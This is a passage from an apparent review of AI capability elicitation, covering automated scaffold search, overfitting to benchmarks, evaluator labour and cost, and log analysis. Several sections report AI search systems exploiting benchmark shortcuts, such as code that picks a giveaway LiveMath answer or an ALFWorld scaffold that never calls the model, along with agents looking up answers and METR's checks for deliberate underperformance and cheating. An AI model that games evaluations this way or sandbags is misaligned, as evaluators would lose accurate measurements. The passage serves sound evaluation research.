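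Take Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified. Meta-Harness raised its score on 48 search tasks by 27.1 points, which is 13 tasks. The tuned scaffold warned the model whenever a patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches in the search set had been short. Disabling that rule lost 3 tasks. The tuned scaffold also called the model 1.44 times as often, so Ding and colleagues gave the original scaffold three attempts per task instead of two, and it gained 3 tasks. That leaves 7 tasks:

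- O = 6.2 points, or 23% of the gain
- T = 6.2 points, or 23%
- G = 14.6 points, or 54%

Some of the residual comes from a message that tells the model when an edit command changed no files. That message seems useful in any repository, whereas a warning about long patches would get in the way wherever the right fix is long. The percentages are rough, since a single task accounts for about 8% of this gain.

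The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. Among those, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half the gain in 14 combinations. The results differed greatly across the four benchmarks. The table gives the average shares for each benchmark, calculated from the individual results.

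| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (inventive associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 results, which raises the average for overfitting. If every benchmark counted equally, the shares would be 44%, 22% and 34%. Neither set of figures applies to automated search in general, because a search exploits whatever is easiest, and that depends on the benchmark.

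### A scaffold that never called the model

The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does chores such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the search set rose from 0% to 100%. The final scaffold never called the small model. Instead, it had rules for choosing every action, a list of likely places to find each of 47 objects, and fixed steps for heating, cooling and cleaning.

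This is a sensible way to play ALFWorld, but it is worthless as elicitation because the score reflects Opus 4.8's knowledge of the game and nothing about Qwen3.5-0.8B. An evaluator who reported it would be crediting Qwen3.5-0.8B with planning skills that the test never exercised. The same risk arises, less visibly, whenever a strong model writes the scaffold for a weak one. The scaffolds tuned for larger executors did use the model, but their prompts and code contained similar recipes.

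A simple precaution is to count the model calls and rerun the scaffold with a much worse model as the executor. If the score barely changes, the scaffold accounts for most of it.

It is harder to say what counts as overfitting when the scaffold does call the model. Mugs are often near coffee machines, and a person would call knowing that common sense. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA was also full of knowledge about one task, yet it worked well on another model. Ding and colleagues count something as overfitting if it relies on patterns in how the benchmark was built, but a list of object locations reflects both those patterns and ordinary knowledge about houses. A different definition would change the figure for ALFWorld, but not the result for the scaffold that makes no model calls.

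### What held-out tests and validation missed

Ding and colleagues kept several kinds of chore out of the ALFWorld search set. The scaffold with no model calls still succeeded in 93.3% of the held-out games. All the games run in the same simulator, so the objects, appliances and commands don't change. The proposer may also have known the benchmark from its training, in which case it could write rules for chores it hadn't seen during the search.

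On LiveMath, the giveaway answer option, which states that a stronger result can be proven, also appeared in the held-out questions. All three search systems found it independently. Meta-Harness wrote code that detects the option's wording and chooses it without calling the model, SkillOpt made it the default answer, and AHE added an instruction to choose it. The smallest model's tuned scaffold scored about 60% on the held-out questions, but it answered every question with this option correctly and did poorly on the rest.

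CREATE has no known giveaway, but it rewards long and varied lists of answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the tuned scaffold called the model 20 times per question, and the original scaffold with matched compute reproduced 49% of the gain. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original scaffold with matched compute did better than the tuned one. Gains of this kind transfer to new questions, since more answers help on any question. A held-out test can't show that running the original scaffold more often would have produced the same gain without a search.

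Engineers often guard against overfitting by choosing the final version on a separate validation set. Ding and colleagues added this step to Meta-Harness. The proposer received only the overall validation score, not the individual tasks. They then tested the scaffold with the best validation score on the held-out set. Average held-out performance rose by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and fell slightly on CREATE. But in 6 of 16 combinations, the scaffold chosen by validation score did worse than the one chosen by search score, and in 14, its held-out gain was smaller than the original search-set gain.

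On LiveMath, validation could hardly have helped, because the validation questions contained the same giveaway. The validation sets were also tiny, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for SWE-bench. If 40 equally good scaffolds each solve half of such tasks in the long run, and their results on 24 tasks are independent, the best of them will score about 70% by luck alone. Choosing by validation score therefore selects partly for luck a second time.

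The search sets were not much bigger. With LiveMath's 35 search questions, the statistical bound on how far a score can overstate true performance exceeds 100 points for an edit of 100 characters, and these scaffolds ran to hundreds of lines. No theorem would have protected the search from overfitting, so whether its gains generalised depended on whether the proposer happened to write general code.

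Lee and colleagues are more optimistic on this point. They argue that coding models tend to write coherent programs instead of hard-coding answers, and that overfitting is easy to see in code, unlike in weights. The results on ALFWorld and LiveMath are strong evidence against the first claim. The second is well supported, because Ding and colleagues found the shortcuts by reading the scaffolds.

### More reliable, or able to solve more?

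In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim and colleagues ran the original and tuned scaffolds up to 128 times on every task to see whether the tuned one solves tasks that the original never solves. They used Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer.

On LawBench, the tuned scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 18.9% to 44.0% with one attempt per case, a gain of 25 points. With 64 attempts per case, the original scaffold solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once and the tuned one solved 56, a gain of 3 points. The tuned scaffold solved 7 cases that the original never solved, but failed on 4 that the original had solved. The 49 cases that both solved account for 21 of the 25 points gained with one attempt. This would be expected if the search had mainly made occasional successes more reliable, as reinforcement learning often does.

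The tuned scaffold also let a smaller model beat a bigger one only when attempts were few. At one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B with the tuned scaffold beat GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold by 16 points. The lead was gone by the eleventh attempt, and at 64 attempts the smaller model was 4 points behind.

This reversal may come partly from how the scaffolds vary between attempts. The model ran at temperature 0, which removes most of its randomness. The original scaffold put a new random selection of examples in each prompt, while the tuned one retrieved the most relevant examples, so its attempts were probably more alike. This similarity is a disadvantage for someone who can check 64 answers, but the 25-point gain is the relevant result for a lawyer who wants one answer and has no answer key.

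Kim and colleagues then tested the scaffold unchanged on three new datasets, with solved examples from each. With 64 attempts, it scored lower than the original scaffold on all three, by 6 points on FiNER (financial terms), 8 on GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) and 11 on Banking77. With one attempt, it was slightly ahead on FiNER and GoEmotions, but that lead disappeared with two.

The tuned scaffold fails on Banking77 because of how its code chooses between prompt templates, which is by the number and length of the labels. One template allows several labels separated by semicolons, which suits LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges. Banking77 has labels of similar number and length, so the scaffold uses the same template there, although every question has exactly one correct label. When a customer in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels,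 and the grader marked the answer wrong even though one of them was right.

Lee and colleagues tested their own scaffold on the same three datasets with a larger model, and reported only the score for one attempt. Their results agree with Kim's more closely than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Their scaffold scored 4 points higher than the best prompt made up of plain examples on FiNER and 2 points higher on GoEmotions, but about 3 points lower on Banking77. The more favourable average in *Meta-Harness* comes largely from the six other datasets.

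### When a scaffold reaches new evidence

A scaffold can do more when the model has to find information than in classification, where the model starts with all the information it will get. For example, one HotpotQA question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search only restated the question, and in 128 runs it never found the article about the producer, George Litto. The tuned scaffold's second search used the name found in the first. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

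With the original query, the agent would have failed however many times it tried. Qwen3-8B had not changed and had evidently been able to read the article all along, but the scaffold changed what the agent could solve on this question, which METR would call elicitation and Li and Liu would call creation.

Such cases were too rare to make much difference overall on hard questions. On the questions that HotpotQA labels hard, the original scaffold solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts, and the tuned ones solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the original scaffold. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the search set. Single-attempt accuracy on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts did not change.

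AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps, gave a better result. Tuning the scaffold raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. With the original scaffold, changing one setting to make the model reason harder also gave 92.1%, so the evaluator could have brought out this ability without tuning the scaffold.

Kim and colleagues also found that the grader could distort such comparisons. HotpotQA's usual grader requires an exact match, so it rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the expected answer was just the band's name. With this grader, Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B. A search optimising for such a grader can gain many points by shortening answers, so Kim and colleagues switched to one that accepts a correct answer inside a sentence.

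### Searches designed to carry over

Other researchers have tried to prevent overfitting while the search is running. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this by restricting what the proposer may write. An edit can't mention a particular task, test or function, and the code can't check for words that occur only in certain tasks. Every new instruction must come with a condition that the agent could apply to a task it has never seen.

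After each failure, HarnessCompass also asks the executor where the scaffold hindered it, and keeps only the answers that the transcript supports. Finally, it develops code changes and instruction changes separately, then merges the useful ones. The researchers searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450, with GPT-5.4 in every role. The starting scaffold had only a command line. The table shows the gains over that scaffold, in percentage points, as the researchers added each part of the method.

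| Search method | Gain on 50 search tasks | Gain on 450 new tasks | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 9.0 | 3.1 | 34% |
| Restrictions only | 8.0 | 6.8 | 85% |
| Restrictions and executor's complaints | 12.0 | 4.2 | 35% |
| All parts, including the merge | 12.0 | 8.8 | 73% |

Restricting the edits preserved most of the gain. Using the executor's reports of problems raised the search score further but lowered the score on new tasks, even with the restrictions in place. The merging step recovered the loss. The last two versions both scored 66% on the search tasks but differed by 4.6 points on new ones, so the search score could not have shown which was better.

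This is good evidence that the gains transfer to new tasks, and with 450 tasks the result is much less noisy than most in this area. But the new tasks come from the same twelve code repositories, and nearly half of the benchmark comes from one of them, so the result doesn't show whether the gains transfer to other kinds of work. The gains also varied between repositories. GPT-5.4's score rose from 35.2% to 58.0% on the documentation tool Sphinx but hardly changed on scikit-learn, where it started at 73.4%.

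Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished scaffold on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score on the 450 tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain of 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet had less room to improve. Unlike many prompts moved between models, the scaffold did not lower Sonnet's score.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits its tasks into training, development and held-out sets. The proposer diagnoses failures on small batches of training tasks, and only patches that help on the batch are tested on the development set. The version with the best development score is then tested once on the held-out tasks. The proposer works on code first and wording later, and it has no access to the grader or the benchmark data. On held-out tasks, the tuned scaffolds beat the original ones by 9.0 points on GAIA2 (assistant tasks), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench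 2.0. They beat the best competing search method by 4.4 to 7.4 points. The held-out tasks are again new items from the benchmarks used in the search.

*MemoHarness* reports a system that records what worked and failed during the scaffold search, then adjusts the scaffold for each new task using the most similar recorded cases, without any feedback from the new task. On Terminal-Bench it solved 80.6% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of the four existing scaffolds tested. Codex is a finished product, so the difference may reflect more than scaffold design. The learned scaffold also raised success by an average of 9.8 points across six other models, but its gains carried over less consistently to other benchmarks.

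### Why the findings differ

The pessimistic and optimistic studies both cover SWE-bench, and their results there nearly agree. Ding and colleagues attribute 90% of the average gain on that benchmark to the residual, the part that might generalise. Fixing real bugs leaves less to exploit than a multiple-choice test with a giveaway answer or a simulator whose rules fit into 500 lines. HarnessCompass, AutoSaddler and *MemoHarness* obtained their main results on coding, command-line and assistant tasks, where repairs to tools and working habits help most.

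However, a large residual does not guarantee transfer. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra compute with Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, but both tuned scaffolds did worse than the original ones on held-out tasks. Their gains on the search set were 4 and 6 tasks out of 48. A search that tries dozens of versions can easily produce gains of that size by luck, and an auditor looking for shortcuts in the code would not detect this.

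The studies also control for different things. Zhang and colleagues used a large held-out set and kept the model the same, but did not give the original scaffold extra compute to match the tuned one, so some of their 8.8-point gain may come from test-time scaling. According to Ding and colleagues, Yike Wang and colleagues (2026) found that automated search did not reliably beat two simpler uses of the same budget: running several attempts in parallel and having the model revise its answer. That would be consistent with real gains on new tasks that a user could also get by simpler methods.

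"Transfer" means different things in these studies. HarnessCompass and AutoSaddler report gains on new items of the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues used a much harder test, moving a scaffold to new datasets and counting tasks solved in many attempts. A scaffold can pass one test and fail the other, as the template with semicolons did when it worked for new LawBench cases but not for bank customers.

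The gains may also depend on which model the scaffold is for. On SWE-bench, AHE found no improvement for Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because such a capable model rarely makes the mistakes that a scaffold can correct. Very weak models can also fail to benefit if they can't follow a scaffold's instructions. According to Ding and colleagues, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Minhua Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's skill at improving a scaffold from its skill at using one.

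Search methods are still changing quickly. The restrictions in HarnessCompass doubled the share of the gain that carried over, compared with AHE. RRSI, which Xia and colleagues published in September 2026, also constrains both what the proposer suggests and how the search selects a winner, with the aim of improving transfer. Results from unrestricted searches may therefore be a poor guide to what searches will achieve in a year.

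In the tests on new datasets and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither Kim nor Zhang ran a new search to compare with the borrowed scaffold, so nobody knows how much of the possible gain that scaffold delivered. This comparison would be the most useful one for finding a model's limits. Lee and colleagues report that a search takes a few hours. Where an automatic grader exists, running a new search is often safer than relying on an old scaffold, as long as someone reads the code the search produces.

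## Evaluators' practice: labour, time and cost

Automated search can rewrite a scaffold in a few hours, but it needs tasks, a grader and working tools, which people usually have to supply. Evaluators do this work for each new model, often during a short period of access before release. The amount of work careful elicitation takes therefore depends largely on how much they can reuse from the previous evaluation.

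### From first run to final score

Suppose a team is testing how well a new model can break into practice servers. It starts with the scaffold from its last evaluation, and a third of the runs crash because the new model writes its tool requests in a slightly different format. An engineer fixes this. Someone then reads the failed runs and sorts them, perhaps using METR's categories, and finds that the model is guessing passwords by hand because it has no suitable program. The team adds one. If the model still chooses poor actions, people may rate its choices or write demonstrations to train it on. The team then reruns everything, finds new failures that the old ones had hidden, and repeats the process until it runs out of time.

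Much of the work of elicitation is tedious but necessary repair. For example, before Starace could compare scaffolds on GAIA, he had to patch the test software so that Gemini could use its web search alongside the other tools.

### How much labour evaluators report

Few evaluators publish how long elicitation takes. METR describes its 2024 guidelines as "hopefully achievable by a small team within a month" if the team is experienced and already set up. It warns that the resulting estimate of a model's abilities will be too low if an easily fixed weakness never appears as a specific failure, and too high if people wrongly label real failures as spurious.

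*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's time-horizon paper, reports that OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received about two to three engineer-weeks of work. The other models used the same scaffold with minor changes at most. The appendix gives no scores from before and after this work, so we can't tell how much it raised performance. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received no such work, still averaged 46% on METR's HCAST software tasks, compared with 38% for the original. The scaffold evidently carried over well enough to show that the newer model was better. We don't know how much more the newer model would have gained from similar work.

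The same paper values an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer. At that rate, two to three 40-hour weeks cost between $11,500 and $17,200, and three people working for four weeks cost about $69,000. Running the models was cheap by comparison, with more than 80% of successful runs costing under a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same task, or less than $57 for a four-hour job. More recently, though, each of ARC Prize's best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more than the labour METR had spent on either of its two models.

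An evaluator with only brief access to a model may get a score without knowing how far it is from the model's limit. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on the two models' capabilities. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

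Recording the score after each week of elicitation work would help evaluators judge whether a model is near its limit. In a hypothetical case, one model scores 40%, 52%, 55% and 56% over four weeks, while another scores 40%, 45%, 51% and 57%. The final scores are almost the same, but the second model was still gaining six points a week when the work stopped. An evaluator should therefore be much less willing to treat 57% as the second model's limit than to treat 56% as the first's.

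### The AI Security Institute's protocol

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist covering experimental design, sharing results within the institute, and writing prompts and scaffolds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on this work in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers automatically graded tests and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents.

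Take an experiment on whether a new prompt improves a model's answers to 200 chemistry questions. Under the two documents together, it would go roughly like this:

1. Write down what the experiment should establish, which baseline to compare against, and how to analyse the results.
2. Set aside a few questions (two to five) for exploration. Divide the rest into a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and a final set that nobody looks at during tuning.
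3. Run a small pilot on the exploratory questions. Check that the software records everything, and that the results are broadly in line with scores the developer has published.
4. Find and fix gross failures, such as unreadable answers or a tool that doesn't work.
5. Try changes to the prompt and settings on the tuning set, including step-by-step reasoning. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that failed.
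6. Fix the best version, run it on the final set, and report the result with its uncertainty.
7. Read transcripts, especially failed ones, throughout the process. If they reveal a fault in the test, decide whether to rerun the affected part.

The check in step 3 matters because a company hosting a model may serve a degraded copy, such as one with compressed weights. But five questions can reveal only a severe fault. The final set is a bigger problem because, with 50 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, which is larger than many elicitation gains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says, however, that its percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

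A split of this kind also tests only whether a gain carries over to new items from the same benchmark. The checklist can't make a prompt work on other benchmarks, and the AI Security Institute doesn't claim that it can. Evaluators can still reuse the procedure and the record of failed attempts, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

The network's guidance also settles a common dispute about fairness. Evaluators should grade every model in the same way, but they needn't give every model the same prompt. A prompt that suits one model and confuses another gives a poor comparison of what each can do. This favours tailoring elicitation to each model, even though that takes more labour.

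### What people find when they read the logs

A log is the full record of a run, including the instructions, every tool call and the grader's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which logs showed that a score was wrong. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved results by over 10%. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict grading led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

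Evaluators may also lower a score after reading the logs, if they find that the agent looked up the answer. Agents have found the answers to security challenges in online blogs, and have fixed bugs by finding the later, corrected version of the code.

The most detailed case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a second model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. This is much stricter than pass@5, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts passes all five only 33% of the time.

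The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which more capable agents failed more often. Two language models then read the logs and judged whether the grader should have accepted the result, and the researchers checked each question by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

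The two averages imply that agents had reliably passed only about 2% of the faulty tasks, so removing half the benchmark nearly doubled the score. The faults were real, but because the search began with tasks that agents failed, it would have been less likely to find faults that made tasks too easy. Kirgis and colleagues describe the original result as under-elicitation, though the repair changed the test, not the agents. This makes the repair unusually easy to reuse. Every later model tested on τ-Bench Airline benefits from the corrected task list, but a different benchmark needs its own inspection.

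They recommend four steps for such an analysis. Evaluators should decide which claim they want to check, make sure the logs contain everything relevant to it, and write a rubric for labelling behaviour and validate it against human judgements. Finally, they should measure how often the labelled behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. For example, if an agent peeks at the answer only in runs it fails, peeking can't have inflated its score.

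One objection to having a model read transcripts is the cost, since a transcript may contain a million tokens and the model may have to read it several times while people refine the rubric. The same money could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge needs only a few passes through a transcript, whereas the agent had to process its growing context at every step. They also argue that checking a transcript for one behaviour is easier than doing the task. Their case is strong when a fault affects many runs, because repeating a faulty test makes the result more precise without correcting the error.

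### How far published tests lag

Academic papers typically test models weaker than the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in papers on medicine, law, coding, education and science, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.85 points in the April 2026 version of their audit, which covered the full text of 4,766 papers, and 10.45 points in a September revision covering 12,668 papers. Both gaps are larger than the 7.9 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5.

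However, the median gap is only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that state when the test took place. The auditors had to estimate the date for the rest, and if their estimate was too late, they compared the model with rivals that did not exist when it was tested. Researchers who record the date may also be more likely to choose recent models. A gap of 3.52 points is a better guide than 10.45 to carefully reported work, and 10.45 may overstate the gap in the literature as a whole.

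These figures concern which model researchers tested, so they don't measure the elicitation gap. To show how poor elicitation might add to the problem, Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that a test falls short on nine settings and that the losses multiply. A 5% loss on each leaves 63% of the full score, and a 10% loss leaves 39%. Losses taken from published coding comparisons leave only about 13%, which is best read as an illustration of how losses can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the losses are not really independent, since extra reasoning can partly replace a missing scaffold. Their figure for a weak scaffold, 53% of the full score, is also the ratio between the two SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many teams had tuned scaffolds to that benchmark.

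Peer-review delays and the price of top models explain part of the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the delays account for about a quarter of the gap, and that a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper one from the same company. But recording the model version, date and reasoning setting takes almost no time or money. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers in the April audit gave the test date, and just over half of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

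### Gains measured in training compute

Evaluators may want to know whether a month of elicitation is worth as much as a larger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with some improvement added, and an unimproved model would need compute C′ to match it, then

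compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Both models must use their training compute as efficiently as possible. Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments, and often could calculate only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

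The table shows some of their estimates. The one-time cost is the compute used for extra training, as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

| Method | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Many | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
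| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | HumanEval (short programs) | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker choosing from 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on instructions and preferences | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These gains were measured on particular benchmarks, and many are narrow. InstructGPT's gain was over 3,900 at following instructions but zero on many other language benchmarks. Extra training compute, by contrast, tends to help across most subjects, so Davidson and colleagues warn that a method with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be worth much less overall than five times the compute.

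Compute-equivalent gain can also make modest differences look enormous. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points whenever training compute doubles. A prompt that adds 10 points is worth two doublings, or a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the prompt adds only 2.5 points on a second benchmark with the same slope, its gain there is 1.4. But on a benchmark where each doubling adds only 1 point, a 10-point improvement is worth ten doublings, or a gain of 1,024. This probably helps explain the figure for InstructGPT, because making a base model bigger is a very inefficient way to teach it to follow instructions.

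Davidson and colleagues did not estimate human labour, which can matter as much as the compute for fine-tuning. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. A fine-tuning run at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, and METR's two to three engineer-weeks would cost about 0.03% of it at most. Many more people can therefore afford elicitation than pretraining.

The figures are partly out of date because they describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built much of the gain from those methods into their models. Forecasts of how fast new methods will add to a model's abilities are very rough. There is too little data on how well different methods combine, and average benchmark gains may be a poor guide to gains on dangerous tasks. The uncertainty matters most to a developer about to release a model's weights, since outsiders can keep applying better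 methods to the same model for years. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before tests show a dangerous level of ability.

### What developers promise

Developers' safety frameworks contain little that would let an outsider check how much elicitation the developers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on every criterion would still score only 54% overall, and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The review found many phrases such as "as appropriate" attached to important decisions.

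The scores cover risk management in general and are based on what companies promise in their documents, so a company may do more elicitation than it has committed to. Even the better commitments are hard to check. The policy that promises to allow for an adversary's resources does not specify them, so either two days of prompt writing or two months of fine-tuning could satisfy it. A commitment that specified the number of engineer-weeks and whether the engineers had access to the weights would be easier to verify, though it would not guarantee skilled work.

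These documents have some legal force. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter scientific standards, requiring evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Outside evaluators can also ask developers about their models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered a checklist of questions during the evaluation of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers can save labour, since a developer already knows things about its model that an outsider might take weeks to infer, but the evaluator has to trust the developer.

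### What evaluators can reuse

The experiments on prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds suggest different answers for different parts of the work. Evaluators also have different work to do for a new task than for a new model.

| Work | For a new task | For a new model | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software, logging, record-keeping | Reuse | Reuse | Standard packages do most of it |
| Repairs to faulty tasks and graders | Repeat | Reuse | Models find suspects, people confirm |
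| Repairs to tools | Reuse if the tools are the same | Retest | Coding agents can do much of it |
| Task knowledge in prompts | Repeat | Often reuse, after a check | Prompt search, given a grader |
| Choice of scaffold | Retest | Retest | Scaffold search, given a grader |
| Demonstrations for fine-tuning | Repeat, unless the same fault limits both tasks | Reuse the examples, repeat the training | Stronger models can write some |
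| Reading and classifying failures | Repeat | Repeat | Models scan everything, people read a sample |

Evaluators need to retest their choice of scaffold even when a new model comes from the same company as the last. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which a developer's own post-training made open-source scaffolds work less well, presumably because the model had adapted to the developer's tools.

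Automation has advanced furthest in reading transcripts, the most tedious part of the work. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and helped it find many cases of cheating. METR expects extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable effort.

People still have to check an AI scanner's work. Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 60 for broken tools. Someone who reads those 60 can count the false flags, but not the cases the scanner missed. If they also read a sample of 100 from the other 940 and find two with broken tools, the scanner has probably missed about 19 in total. When the next model fails in a new way, someone has to read a new sample.
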